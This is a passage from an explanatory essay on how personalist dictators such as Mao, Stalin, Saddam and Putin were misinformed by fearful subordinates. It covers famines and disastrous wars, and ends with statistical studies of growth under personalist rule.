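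He and Wu emphasise fear instead of ambition. Across about 1,400 counties, they found that where the Anti-Rightist Campaign had claimed more victims, officials exaggerated harvests more, took more grain and presided over more deaths. Because purges might have been harsher in places already run by zealots, He and Wu used the timing of the Communists' advance in the civil war. Counties that happened to come under Communist control later had more purge victims and higher famine mortality. This comparison is imperfect because late conquest might also have affected a county in other ways. Earlier studies found that provinces taken late tended to get more zealous leaders, though He and Wu found no sign that the purge itself changed what kind of person became county party secretary.

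Meng and colleagues found that during China's Great Famine, the places that produced more food per head had more deaths, although in most famines people starve where food is scarcest. Neither ambition nor fear explains this pattern.

In a study of 19 Chinese provinces, the 1959 harvest left rural people an average of 2,329 calories a day after the state had taken its share. An average person needed an estimated 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child development, and only 804 to avoid starving. The 804 figure looks low, and the calculation makes no allowance for seed, animal feed or spoiled grain. Still, the average was above even the higher requirement, so a famine this large must have involved very unequal distribution.

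To avoid relying on faked harvest figures from China's Great Leap Forward, researchers estimated each province's output from its weather, land, soil and rural population, based on how these related to output in other years. More productive provinces had higher death rates during the famine but not in normal years. The researchers then checked 511 counties using the 1990 census, since a severe famine leaves few survivors among people born just before or during it. Counties with better growing conditions had unusually few survivors from those birth years.

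Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's quota before the harvest, using figures that were often two or more years old, and took a larger share from fertile regions. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. Harvests are normal four years in five and 20% smaller in the fifth. The government plans to give everyone the same amount on average.

| | Region A (fertile) | Region B (poorer) | City |
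|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota taken or given | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year, the region that grows the most food is the only one that goes hungry, because its harvest falls by more tonnes than other regions' harvests while its quota stays the same.

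Meng and her co-authors estimate that this mechanism caused between 32% and 43% of famine deaths, depending on what they control for. They call the calculation crude, and it can't separate the harm of taking too much grain from the harm of sending relief too late. Adding their estimate to Kung and Chen's 17% would be misleading, because the 17% is unreliable and the two causes can overlap. For example, exaggerated harvest reports in one year could raise the fixed quotas in a later one.

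Region A in the table starves even though nobody lies, because the quotas are fixed. An honest report of the 1959 harvest would have helped only if the government had been willing to change its quotas after receiving it. The government may have fixed quotas partly because officials lied, since a local leader has less reason to misreport his harvest if his quota won't change. But fixing them kept the government from responding to true reports as well as false ones.

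### Did Mao know?

Some people object that Mao was well enough informed and didn't care. If so, the Great Leap Forward was a result of harmful aims, which better advice can't fix.

In 1957 Mao warned party members against "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, so he understood the danger before the Leap began. He read the April 1959 report on hunger and Peng's letter. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein, whom He and Wu cite, argues that Mao welcomed the invented yields because he needed them to silence colleagues who opposed the Leap. China also kept exporting grain. Exports were only about 2% of the harvest in the late 1950s, but 2% of the 1959 harvest would have fed roughly 14 million people for a year at the average rural ration.

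Dikötter quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Critics reply that Mao was talking about cancelling half of his industrial projects to finish the rest, in which case the remark is not evidence of his attitude to famine.

There is also evidence that Mao was deceived. The granaries held about a quarter of what Beijing expected. Anhui's leader, Zeng Xisheng, refused to pass on orders from Beijing, including Mao's, that would have reined in the Great Leap Forward. Meng and colleagues think it possible that party leaders sincerely expected output to keep growing. Mao also had a selfish reason to prevent a famine, since the peasants were the party's main supporters.

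Mao's ignorance seems a good explanation for 1958 but a poor one for what followed Lushan. By then Peng, a senior colleague who gained nothing by inventing bad news, had warned Mao, who then ruined him. Perhaps Mao believed that Peng was exaggerating. The archives can show which reports reached Mao's desk, but not whether he believed them. It is also possible that ruining Peng served Mao's own aims. If he cared most about his supremacy in the party, it may not have been a mistake in Treisman's sense, however much the peasants suffered.

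Better advice would probably have helped most in 1958, before Mao had staked his authority on the Great Leap Forward. A reliable count of that year's harvest could have led to lower quotas without anyone having to accuse him. By July 1959, any report that the Leap was failing also strengthened his critics' case. An adviser with no ambitions might have escaped the suspicion of plotting that fell on Peng Dehuai, but the report would still have been useful to Mao's rivals.

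Accurate information could also have made things worse for the peasants. Meng and her co-authors note that the state's share of the harvest was already rising quickly before the famine. This may have happened because officials exaggerated, or because Beijing was learning more accurately how much each region could produce, and so how much it could take.

### How Mao kept power

Mao did lose some authority. In April 1959 he gave up the state presidency to Liu Shaoqi but remained party chairman. Early in 1962, about seven thousand officials met in Beijing to discuss what had gone wrong. Liu blamed the disaster 30% on nature and 70% on human error, and Mao criticised himself. Liu and Deng Xiaoping then took over much of the daily management of the economy.

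Peng Zhen, the party boss of Beijing (no relation to the defence minister), said in 1962 that Mao's mistakes should be open to criticism too. He had risen as one of Mao's enforcers and thought their closeness protected him. According to China Books Review (2026), he had helped destroy a legal system that might have saved him. In 1966 he became one of the first senior victims of the Cultural Revolution, in which Mao turned students, and later the army, against his own party. Liu died in custody in 1969, and Peng Dehuai died in 1974 after years of abuse. Mao died in office, and the party still governs China.

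The peasants, who suffered most from the famine, were in no position to overthrow him. They lived in scattered villages that they couldn't legally leave, and many were too weak to work, let alone rebel. City dwellers could have caused more trouble, but the government usually kept their rations above subsistence. It told peasants that bad weather and corrupt local officials were to blame for the famine, and let them punish village leaders for it.

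Mao's colleagues could have removed him, but most of them had supported the Great Leap Forward and joined in denouncing Peng Dehuai. Lin Biao, who owed his post to Peng's fall, ran the army and defended Mao at the 1962 meeting. Mao also let the others abandon his policies, so they were able to end the famine without taking the risk of deposing him.

### Stalin's famine and the surprise of 1941

The Soviet famine of 1932–33, which Mao had in mind when he spoke of Stalin's mistake, also followed forced collectivisation and heavy grain collection. Meng and colleagues cite an estimate by the historians Davies and Wheatcroft that up to 6.5 million people died across the Soviet Union. Again, the fertile regions suffered badly. Even conservative figures suggest that the state left Ukraine about 1,671 calories per person per day, well above the starvation threshold that Meng and colleagues use. They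 offer the Soviet case as a parallel for others to test, since they did not study it in the same detail.

Soviet archives leave little doubt that Stalin knew people were starving. In August 1932 he wrote to his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that they might lose Ukraine, and he later approved cuts to its grain quota. In January 1933 he ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a farming region in southern Russia, to look for food. That spring the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov told him in a letter that officials were torturing peasants to find grain. Stalin sent some food to Sholokhov's district but replied that the peasants were waging a silent war against Soviet power.

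Historians disagree about whether Stalin wanted to crush Ukraine as a nation or to protect his industrial plans however many people died. On either view, he didn't need a better-informed adviser to tell him about the hunger. He saw it as a form of resistance, so he could take reports that it was getting worse as evidence of more resistance.

Stalin's opponents in the party tried to use the crisis against him. In 1932 Martemyan Ryutin, a former Moscow official, circulated a long document calling for Stalin's removal, and the secret police arrested Ryutin and his circle. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin had three of the army's five marshals killed and purged tens of thousands of officers, though many later returned to service. The purge made a coup less likely and left the army with worse commanders, as the loyalty-competence trade-off predicts. The army was also growing so fast that it would have lacked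 experienced officers even without the purge.

The damage became clear in June 1941, when Germany invaded and caught Soviet forces unprepared. The British government and Stalin's own agents in Berlin and Tokyo had sent him many warnings. In March, Filipp Golikov, who ran military intelligence after Stalin dismissed his predecessor, passed on accurate reports of German plans. But he concluded that talk of war that spring was British or even German disinformation, which was close to what Stalin already believed. A few days before the attack, an agent in the German air ministry reported that preparations were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the man a disinformer.

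Stalin had some reason to doubt the warnings of a German invasion. Several predicted dates had already passed, the Germans were spreading false explanations for their troop movements, and Britain would have benefited from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. But he had made it safer for an intelligence chief to agree with his doubts than to challenge them. This failure differed from the famine because Stalin badly wanted to avoid being caught by surprise. An adviser he trusted could have helped him do that and saved a great many soldiers.

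By the end of June the Germans had taken Minsk, and Stalin withdrew to his country house. Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the Politburo, recalled that when he and others came to ask Stalin to lead a new war cabinet, Stalin looked as if he expected them to arrest him. Mikoyan wrote this years later and may have embellished it, but nobody tried to remove Stalin. None of his colleagues had an independent base of support, and a struggle for power during the invasion might have destroyed them all. Stalin had the commander of the Western Front shot for the defeat, and victory in 1945 made Stalin's position stronger than ever.

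### North Korea in the 1990s

North Korea's famine had causes outside the ruler's control. The country lost cheap fuel and other supplies when the Soviet Union collapsed, and floods ruined crops in 1995. The leadership made the famine far worse by keeping a failing system of collective farms and state rations while maintaining an enormous army. Meng and colleagues report the common belief that two to three million people died, about a tenth of the population, but warn that reliable studies are scarce. Most later demographic estimates are between a few hundred thousand and one million.

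Historians cannot check what Kim Jong Il knew as they have done for Stalin, because the North Korean regime survives and its archives are closed. He certainly knew of the food shortage, since his government asked for foreign aid in 1995. The South Korean press later published what it said was a speech he gave in December 1996. In it Kim complains that the shortage is causing disorder, blames party officials, and says that his father told him to concentrate on the party and the army and leave the economy to others. If the text is genuine, he knew about the disaster and had decided that others were responsible for dealing with it.

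Kim gave the army and the capital priority for food, which kept the loyalty of the people who could have overthrown him. Foreign donors, including governments that considered him an enemy, helped feed the rest of the country. Many hungry people crossed into China or began trading in illegal markets, which kept them alive without giving them a way to organise against him.

If the regime fell, South Korea might absorb the North as West Germany had absorbed the East in 1990, and Kim's officers could lose their careers or go to prison. By Paine's argument about armies, that also gave them a reason to defend Kim. He died in office in 2011, and his son Kim Jong Un succeeded him.

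## Rulers brought down by their own wars

Several dictators have lost power by blundering into a war. Their enemies had armies, unlike the peasants who starved under Mao, Stalin and Kim Jong Il. The dictators who fell differed in what they believed, who could have corrected them and who finally removed them.

### Amin and Pol Pot

Idi Amin's soldiers crossed from Uganda into Tanzania in October 1978, after a mutiny in his army. Historians disagree about whether he ordered the attack or took credit for it after his troops chased mutineers over the border. He then announced that he had annexed about 1,800 square kilometres of Tanzania, and offered to settle the matter with its president, Julius Nyerere, in a boxing match.

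Amin seems to have thought that Nyerere would put up with the loss or bargain over it. Few people could tell him otherwise, since he had killed, dismissed or frightened away many of his trained officers. Nyerere needed weeks to assemble an army, but it drove Amin's troops out and then advanced into Uganda with Ugandan exiles who wanted to overthrow him. Libya sent troops to save Amin, but they couldn't stop the advance. The Tanzanians took Kampala, the capital, in April 1979. Amin fled and lived in Saudi Arabia until his death in 2003.

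Amin had already survived the economic collapse he caused by expelling Uganda's Asian minority, who ran much of the country's trade, in 1972. He had also survived several attempts to kill or depose him. His fall did not end tyranny in Uganda. Milton Obote, whom Amin had overthrown in 1971, returned to power after a disputed election in 1980, and his army killed civilians on a large scale in the civil war that followed.

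Pol Pot led the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that took over Cambodia in 1975. Between one and a half and two million people died under his rule, and nobody inside the country managed to remove him. In 1977 his troops began large raids on villages in Vietnam, which had several times Cambodia's population and one of the most experienced armies in the world. Vietnam counterattacked in force at the end of the year but withdrew in January 1978, and Pol Pot treated the withdrawal as a victory. That May his radio station broadcast the claim that if every Cambodian soldier killed thirty Vietnamese, two million soldiers would be more than enough to kill Vietnam's entire population of fifty million.

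The commanders of Cambodia's Eastern Zone, which bordered Vietnam, had the best reason to know how strong the Vietnamese were. Pol Pot suspected them of treason and purged them in 1978, removing people who could have warned him. The zone's leader killed himself, and some of the survivors fled to Vietnam, which used them to form a new Cambodian government to replace Pol Pot's.

Vietnam invaded Cambodia on 25 December 1978 and took the capital, Phnom Penh, within two weeks. China had armed Pol Pot but sent no troops to defend him. He spent most of the next two decades leading guerrillas near the Thai border. Vietnam set up another one-party state. Hun Sen, a Khmer Rouge officer who had defected in 1977, became prime minister in 1985 and stayed in office until 2023, when his son succeeded him.

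### Galtieri and his fellow officers

General Leopoldo Galtieri, Argentina's president, shared power with the heads of the navy and air force in a junta. In April 1982, during an economic crisis and growing protests, the junta seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims. Its members expected Britain to protest and then negotiate, and the United States to stay neutral.

Egorov and Sonin call Argentina's defeat highly predictable but concede that some people think the junta had reasons to expect a mild response. In 1976 Argentina had set up a base on Southern Thule, another British island, and Britain hadn't used force to remove it. Britain had also announced that it would withdraw the only naval ship it regularly kept in the area.

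The junta kept its plan within a small circle, so few officials or diplomats could question it. The day before the landing, Ronald Reagan telephoned Galtieri to warn him that Britain would fight. By then the Argentine fleet was at sea and calling it back would have been humiliating, so the accurate warning came too late to be of much use.

The Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, and within days Galtieri's fellow generals had forced him out. British troops never threatened the Argentine mainland. Other generals commanded soldiers of their own and could replace Galtieri without destroying the regime they belonged to, which nobody around Amin or Pol Pot could do. But the defeat had discredited the armed forces as a whole. They allowed an election in 1983, and Argentina became a democracy. Galtieri's misjudgement had led to a catastrophe that ended both his rule and the tyranny.

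### Saddam's wars of 1980 and 1990

Historians know much more about what Saddam Hussein heard from his subordinates, because American-led forces captured his government's records in 2003, including tapes of private meetings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*, American researchers drew on interviews with dozens of captured leaders and on hundreds of thousands of documents. The resulting history, the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), was written mainly by Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray.

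The people interviewed had a motive to blame Saddam for everything, since many of them were prisoners and he couldn't respond. They also blamed each other. Saddam's secretary said Saddam was largely unaware of the army's weaknesses, while others said the secretary had helped deceive him. The tapes and documents are better evidence, because the people who made them didn't expect their enemies to use them.

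In 1980, Saddam decided to invade Iran while staying at a holiday resort, without consulting any of his advisers. The war lasted eight years and killed hundreds of thousands of people. At a low point in 1982, he asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down temporarily and return once there was peace. Saddam had him taken away, and the next day the minister's wife received his body in pieces. This account comes from one of the minister's relatives, who later ran Iraq's arms industry. He said the other ministers then unanimously insisted that Saddam stay.

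Saddam consulted only his son-in-law before he invaded Kuwait in August 1990. He knew he might have to fight the Americans. That April he had told the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat that Iraq would defeat them and drive them out of the region. He admitted that they had a bigger air force and more rockets, but he underestimated how much those advantages would matter.

Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, had no part in the decision. After the invasion he wrote two reports warning that war with America was now inevitable and that Iraq would lose. On 18 September he presented them to Saddam, who grew angry and ended the meeting before Khazraji had finished. Saddam later dismissed him. An Iraqi brigadier recalled that no senior officer dared propose leaving Kuwait before the American deadline of 15 January 1991, because that might have implied the invasion had been a mistake.

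Saddam could not learn much from his spies either. In autumn 1990 he told his closest advisers that he had forbidden the intelligence services to interpret American politics. He said that without hard facts they would draw conclusions from newspapers, which he could do himself.

The American-led coalition drove Saddam's army out of Kuwait early in 1991, and the Shia in the south and the Kurds in the north rebelled. He survived because the coalition didn't march on Baghdad and because he still had the Republican Guard, which he had built up to protect the regime from the regular army and the public. The Guard had achieved little against the Americans, but it crushed the rebels.

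### How defeat became victory

Saddam learned the wrong lesson from surviving the 1991 war. Using the captured records, Woods and Mark Stout found in *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* (2010) that he considered the war a modest success because he believed the Americans had tried to remove him and failed. When President George H. W. Bush lost the 1992 election, Saddam told party members that "Bush fell and Iraq lasted".

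For a short time his officers could be fairly frank. In a 1991 study, the defence ministry admitted that the coalition's air power had vastly outweighed Iraq's defences and that its own pilots had often been afraid to fly. But its officials estimated that Iraq had shot down between 44 and 150 aircraft, while the coalition initially counted 38 lost to enemy action. They explained the missing wreckage by suggesting that the planes had crashed in Saudi Arabia or the sea.

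Iraqi accounts of the war grew more flattering over time. Iraq had fired about forty missiles at Israel, which killed two people, but in 2001 Iraqi military intelligence listed an Israeli airport and a nuclear reactor among the targets that Iraq had hit effectively. Iraq's only ground offensive of the war had briefly taken the Saudi town of Khafji, but according to an Iraqi account, it left one brigade with nothing but its name. Saddam had helped to plan the attack, and Iraq's war college taught it as a model.

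General Raad Hamdani of the Republican Guard described how this orthodoxy took hold. At a conference in December 1995 he told Saddam that the Americans could see and destroy any heavy units Iraq built, so the army should switch to light infantry and guerrilla war. Saddam answered that if Hamdani were right, all the officers in the room would be dead. Two other speakers who had meant to make similar arguments changed their reports. A couple of days later the air force, which had been due to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996, told Saddam that it would be stronger by then.

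Hamdani told this story to American interviewers after the war, and it makes him look good, but captured records support it. They show that at a conference the month before, which may have been the same one Hamdani described, Saddam scolded his officers for using American figures on the damage from air attacks and ordered them to correct their study. His reply to Hamdani was also bad reasoning, since an audience of survivors was poor evidence of how deadly the war had been, and even poorer evidence of how deadly a future war would be, when the Americans might not stop.

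### Why the invasion of 2003 surprised him

By 2003 Saddam believed that a coup was the greatest danger to him and that the Americans would never fight their way to Baghdad. He thought they couldn't bear casualties, because they had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 soldiers, while Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle against Iran. They had also ended the 1991 war early, left Somalia after small losses, and then attacked him and the Serbs only from the air. He also counted on France and Russia, which had valuable contracts in Iraq, to prevent an invasion.

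His fear of a coup had a basis too, since plotters had made several attempts in the 1990s, including at least one from inside the Republican Guard. He protected himself in ways that ruined his army:

- He kept the Republican Guard out of Baghdad and wouldn't let the army have maps of the city.
- His security forces stopped units from coordinating their plans with the units next to them.
- Moving even a minor unit often required his personal approval.
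- Many senior officers stopped meeting socially, in case the secret police took it for a conspiracy.

This goes further than the loyalty-competence trade-off in Egorov and Sonin's model, in which the ruler chooses only how able his adviser is. Saddam also prevented competent officers from using their abilities. Hamdani was still commanding a Republican Guard corps in 2003, but when he objected that the plan for defending Baghdad was unworkable, Saddam's son Qusay replied that his father had already approved it.

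Some subordinates lied for money as well as from fear. Officials in the arms industry promised weapons they knew they couldn't build, then faked designs to show progress. University professors exaggerated their results because Saddam rewarded promising inventors with cash and cars. In December 2002 a group of Republican Guard commanders decided to tell him how unready the army was. His secretary met them beforehand and told them they must make him happy, so they lied too.

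Saddam had misled his enemies too. According to Opinio Juris' *What Was Saddam Thinking?* (2006), a summary of the American findings, he had no weapons of mass destruction but wanted his neighbours to think he might. A few months before the war, he finally decided to cooperate fully with international inspectors, but he had lied so often that nobody believed him.

On 30 March 2003, ten days into the invasion, Saddam's secretary told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would therefore accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. American tanks were then about a hundred miles south of Baghdad, which fell in April. American soldiers captured Saddam that December, and the new Iraqi government hanged him in 2006. Iraq held elections, but under foreign occupation and amid a civil war.

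Better military advice would probably not have saved Saddam. Hamdani wanted to fight inside the cities, but the Joint Center for Operational Analysis team concluded that this would have killed more coalition soldiers without changing the result. Woods and Stout suggest Saddam's best hope was a political deal that left him in charge of Iraq. To seek one in time, he would have had to believe that the Americans were coming for him. Even the few Iraqi generals who expected a ground invasion thought a long bombing campaign would come first. Saddam had overruled accurate warnings before. Several aides said he trusted his intuition above any report and sometimes took his decisions from dreams.

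### Hitler's gambles of 1941

Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 while still at war with Britain, and declared war on the United States that December while still fighting both. Egorov and Sonin argue that these decisions made the war unwinnable for Germany by the end of the year, and cite them as examples of a dictator's unforced errors.

Some historians, notably Adam Tooze, see Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and his declaration of war on America more as gambles by a man who thought time was against him. Germany was short of oil and food, and bought much of both from the Soviet Union. Britain wouldn't make peace and could draw on American factories, which would soon outproduce Germany's. If waiting also meant defeat, a quick attack with poor odds might have been the best choice left. War with America also looked likely whatever Hitler did, and by December 1941 Japan's attack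 on Pearl Harbor had given him an ally to keep the Americans busy in the Pacific.

Bad information made the gamble look better than it was. German intelligence greatly underestimated the Soviet army. In a secretly recorded conversation in 1942, Hitler told Finland's commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that if anyone had told him the Soviets had 35,000 tanks, he would have called them mad. Most of his generals had also expected a quick victory, so he had not simply frightened them into agreeing. An adviser with a correct count of Soviet tanks might have made him hesitate, but couldn't have freed him from the dilemma he had created by starting a war of conquest. He could escape that only by giving up his aims.

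German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and failed. He shot himself in April 1945 with Soviet troops a few streets away.

### Putin's war in Ukraine

Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made sense only if the Ukrainian government collapsed quickly. *Why Putin is Losing* (Koning, 2022) reported that two weeks into the invasion, the city of Kherson was Russia's only significant gain, and columns of vehicles up to 60 kilometres long were waiting for fuel and repairs.

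Putin could have found better advice about invading Ukraine in the newspapers. Before the invasion, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, predicted in an article that Ukrainians would fight hard and that Russia would not win quickly. The people around Putin were less likely to contradict him. Egorov and Sonin note that he had given senior government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Three days before the invasion, Russian television showed him correcting his foreign intelligence chief, who had stumbled over the answer Putin wanted.

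The evidence about Putin is weaker than the Iraqi tapes. Accounts of what his spies told him in private come largely from unnamed officials, and his archives are closed. American officials also feared that Kyiv would fall within days, so someone with good intelligence and no reason to fear Putin could have made the same mistake about Ukrainian resistance.

There is also evidence that Russian officers have since misreported the war. Russian military bloggers complain of "beautiful reports", in which commanders present a small raid as the capture of a village. Rob Lee, an American analyst quoted in Charter 97's *Как генералы обманывают Путина* (2026), says that commanders receive unrealistic tasks and deadlines and distort their reports because they fear dismissal. A source in tv3.lt's *Putinui koją kiša savi?*, which relays an article from the Financial Times, describes such a claim passing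 from colonel to general and then to Putin. By the time it reaches him, the soldiers may already have retreated, and orders then come down to attack from positions that Russia doesn't hold.

Officers have also started using AI to fake the evidence. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, counted at least 35 videos from June to August 2026 that might be AI forgeries, and concluded that ten certainly were. One appeared to show the capture of Sviatohirsk, a town in eastern Ukraine. A Ukrainian general went there to show that Russia didn't hold it.

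In the autumn of 2026 Putin claimed that his army had taken about 6,500 square kilometres since January. The institute's estimates put the net gain from January to September at about 145, according to Kurir's *GENERALI LAGALI PUTINA, A ON SADA OBMANJUJE AMERIKANCE!*, while the Financial Times put it at up to 1,500. Even the higher estimate is less than a quarter of Putin's figure.

Putin may not believe the figure himself. The institute thinks senior Russian officials probably do have a false picture of the front, but it also thinks the Kremlin uses inflated claims to press Ukraine and the West to give up land. Saddam's tapes showed he privately believed much of what he said in public. Without similar records from Moscow, nobody can be sure the same is true of Putin.

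Russia has suffered heavy human and economic losses in the war. ynet's *החזית קפואה, המלחמה בוערת* cites an estimate by The Economist of 1.4 to 2.1 million Russian casualties, including 374,000 to 500,000 dead. LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?* gives a lower estimate of at least 280,000 dead. The economy ministry has cut its 2026 growth forecast to 0.4%. ynet also cites a Reuters report that Ukrainian strikes have shut down about 30% of Russia's oil-refining capacity.

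In return, Russia holds about a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea, which it took in 2014. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) reported that the front line barely moved between May and November and that Russia lost more ground than it gained in September and October. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced a prisoner exchange but no progress on territory. American and European intelligence agencies believe Putin wants to keep fighting until at least the end of winter, according to NV's *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (2026).

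In March 2022 Koning reported predictions that the toll of the war might eventually bring down Putin's regime. He also cited the political scientists Jessica Weeks and Jeff Colgan, who thought Putin's oil and his control of the security services made him stronger than other dictators in his position. So far they look right, since Putin was still in power at the beginning of December 2026, nearly five years after the invasion. In *The Putin Myth*, Stoner (2023) argued that military failure was destroying Putin's reputation for competence, and that he was replacing persuasion with fear. The police arrested thousands of protesters in the first weeks of the war, and almost all the independent media closed or went into exile.

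The most dangerous moment came in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, sent an armed column towards Moscow after months of accusing the defence ministry of incompetence. He called off the march within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. More recently, the Russia analyst Dara Massicot told the Financial Times that the Kremlin felt no pressure at home to answer for its false claims of victory.

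### Who did the removing

Foreign armies removed Amin, Pol Pot, Saddam and Hitler, and fellow officers removed Galtieri. Saddam's career shows most clearly that error alone wasn't enough to bring a ruler down. He made similar misjudgements in 1980, 1990 and 2003, with similar people around him, and survived the first two wars. In 2003 his enemies were determined to reach Baghdad, as they had not been in 1991. His precautions against a coup kept Iraqi officers from overthrowing him, but they also helped the Americans do so.

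A self-inflicted catastrophe therefore seems to end a tyranny only when somebody is willing and able to use it. Putin's position is stronger than Saddam's was because Russia has nuclear weapons and no foreign army is likely to march on Moscow. His own officials and officers could still remove him, though he has had decades to choose people who won't.

We can't use these cases to estimate how often a disastrous war brings down a ruler, because they are famous partly for ending badly. Putin took Crimea in 2014 after consulting only a few aides, and he suffered little for it at the time. If he had stopped there, nobody would cite him as an example of a dictator ruined by bad advice.

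Hindsight also makes the warnings look better than they did at the time. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* quotes the historian MacGregor Knox, who thought contempt for Mussolini's failure had kept scholars from analysing his decisions on their own terms. Hindsight could also distort how we judge Khazraji, whom people remember because he was right about Kuwait. Many German generals opposed Hitler's plan to attack France, but France fell in six weeks in 1940. After that, Hitler had some reason to trust his own judgement over theirs, and they had less reason to argue when he proposed to invade the Soviet Union.

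## Statistics on how personalist rulers perform

To find out whether dictators usually govern badly, researchers have to count the uneventful years as well as the disasters, and compare rulers who answer to nobody with those who answer to a party or a junta. They have done this mainly for economic growth and war.

Blattman and colleagues averaged yearly economic growth in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Democracies grew by 2.4% a year, institutionalised autocracies by 2.31% and personalist autocracies by 1.37%.

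After fifty years at those rates, an institutionalised autocracy's economy would be 3.1 times its original size, and a personalist autocracy's would have roughly doubled. If the two economies started at the same size, the institutionalised one would end up about 59% larger. These averages overstate long-run growth in volatile economies, because an economy that shrinks by 20% and then grows by 20% has an average growth rate of zero but ends up 4% smaller. Growth was more erratic in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, so both probably grew somewhat more slowly over the long run than their averages.

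Still, a country growing at 1.37% hasn't collapsed, even if it is poorer than it could have been. Over the seven years or so that the average autocratic leader lasts, the gap adds up to only something less than 7%. Few subjects would notice a loss of that size, since they can't see how their country would have done under a different government.

### Comparing countries with their own past

The raw averages could mislead. Personalist rulers may take over countries that would have grown slowly under anyone, or seize power during a slump and get the blame for it. Blattman and his co-authors therefore estimated this equation for the years 1960 to 2010:

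log income per head = *a* × (autocracy) + *b* × (personalist autocracy) + income in each of the last four years + country effect + year effect + error.

The terms in brackets equal one if the description fits the country that year, and zero otherwise. So *a* is the gap between democracies and institutionalised autocracies, and *b* is the further gap between institutionalised and personalist autocracies. The country effect removes the influence of a country's permanent features, such as geography, and the year effect removes shocks that hit every country, such as a world recession. The four years of past income, each with its own weight, control for slumps that began before the regime changed.

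Because of the country effect, a country that stayed personalist throughout contributes almost nothing to the estimate of *b*, which depends on countries that changed type. In the version that Blattman and his co-authors present first, the data contain 193 changes, including 43 from institutionalised to personalist autocracy and 34 in the other direction.

*b* measures the effect of personal rule on an economy only if the equation omits nothing that both brings strongmen to power and slows growth afterwards. Controlling for past income can't rule out such a factor. For example, elites who expect their country's oil to run out might let one man take over before the economy has begun to suffer. Blattman and his co-authors urge caution about causal claims for this reason, and the January 2026 version of their study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

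### Who counts as a personalist ruler

The result also depends on how researchers identify personalist rulers. Blattman and his co-authors tried six measures. The table gives the difference in income between personalist and institutionalised autocracies in the first year after a change of regime.

| What the measure looks at | Personalist compared with institutionalised | Clearly different from zero? |
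|---|---|---|
| Offices the ruler holds, and his freedom from party and army | −0.99% | Yes |
| Branches of government that can veto a policy | −0.86% | Yes |
| Geddes and colleagues' categories of regime | −0.64% | No |
| The ruler's hold over the party, army and security forces | +0.12% | No |
| Institutional limits on the chief executive | +0.06% | No |
| Courts, legislature and other legal checks | +0.23% | No |

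Only two of the six measures show a clear penalty. On those two, personalist autocracies also do worse than democracies, while institutionalised autocracies match democracies on all six. Blattman and his co-authors therefore argue that anyone who believes autocracy slows growth should believe that personalist regimes account for the slowdown.

Measures of personalism often classify different rulers as personalist. On a scale where one means perfect agreement and zero means none, most pairs of these measures score around 0.2, while measures of autocracy score between 0.73 and 0.92. All six personalism measures count Pinochet's Chile as personalist, with slightly different dates, but they differ on whether Mao's China was.

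The table shows no growth penalty for the measure of the ruler's hold over the party, army and security forces, even though this measure gives more weight to coercion than the one in the top row. This is a problem for the theory that growth is slow mainly because subordinates are afraid, since the penalty should then have been easy to see there.

The choice of income data also matters, though less. With later editions of the World Bank's figures, the gap for Geddes and colleagues' categories grows and mostly passes a loose test of significance. The result for legal checks moves in the opposite direction, with personalist regimes doing better than institutionalised ones, and that difference also passes the test in three data series. The political scientist Joan Timoneda challenged the general claim in 2024, finding that many highly personalist regimes do well. That finding is consistent with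 a modest average penalty, since many personalist regimes can still do better than the average institutionalised one.

Data covering a longer period also support the idea that personalist rule slows growth. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, studied autocracies going back to about 1800 and measured growth five years after classifying each regime. Single-party regimes grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than personalist ones, close to the gap in the raw averages. Autocracies with better-organised parties also grew faster. But autocracies whose legislatures could question and investigate the ruler grew slightly more slowly, if anything, so not every check on a ruler seems to help growth.

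Another possible explanation is that hybrid regimes, which are partly democratic, do worst and personalist rulers run many of them. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) separated democracies, autocracies and hybrid regimes in about 170 countries up to 2024, and found that hybrid regimes lowered income per head by about 20%. Blattman and his co-authors tested this explanation by treating full autocracies as a separate group. With the measure in the top row of the table, the personalist penalty stayed between about 0.7% and 1.1%. In one version, full autocracies also did clearly better than hybrids. Both explanations may be right, since a strongman can run either kind of regime.

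### Bad decisions or frightened investors

Blattman and his co-authors looked at what else changed when a country became personalist, to find out why growth was slower. On the measure in the top row, private investment was about 4.5% lower than under institutionalised autocracy, while public investment was no different. The chance of a riot in a given year was about nine percentage points higher, against an average of 25%. On the veto measure, fewer children went to school, more children died young, and civil war was more common.

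Most of these findings can be explained without assuming the ruler is ignorant. Investment could be low because people fear that the ruler will seize their assets, and a ruler who needs only a few supporters can neglect village schools at little risk. In comments to UChicago Harris (2025), Blattman emphasised decisions that depend on "one person's whims", while Gehlbach emphasised whether a government can make credible commitments. If Gehlbach is right, a personalist ruler with perfect advice would still have a slow economy, because nobody could rely on his promises.

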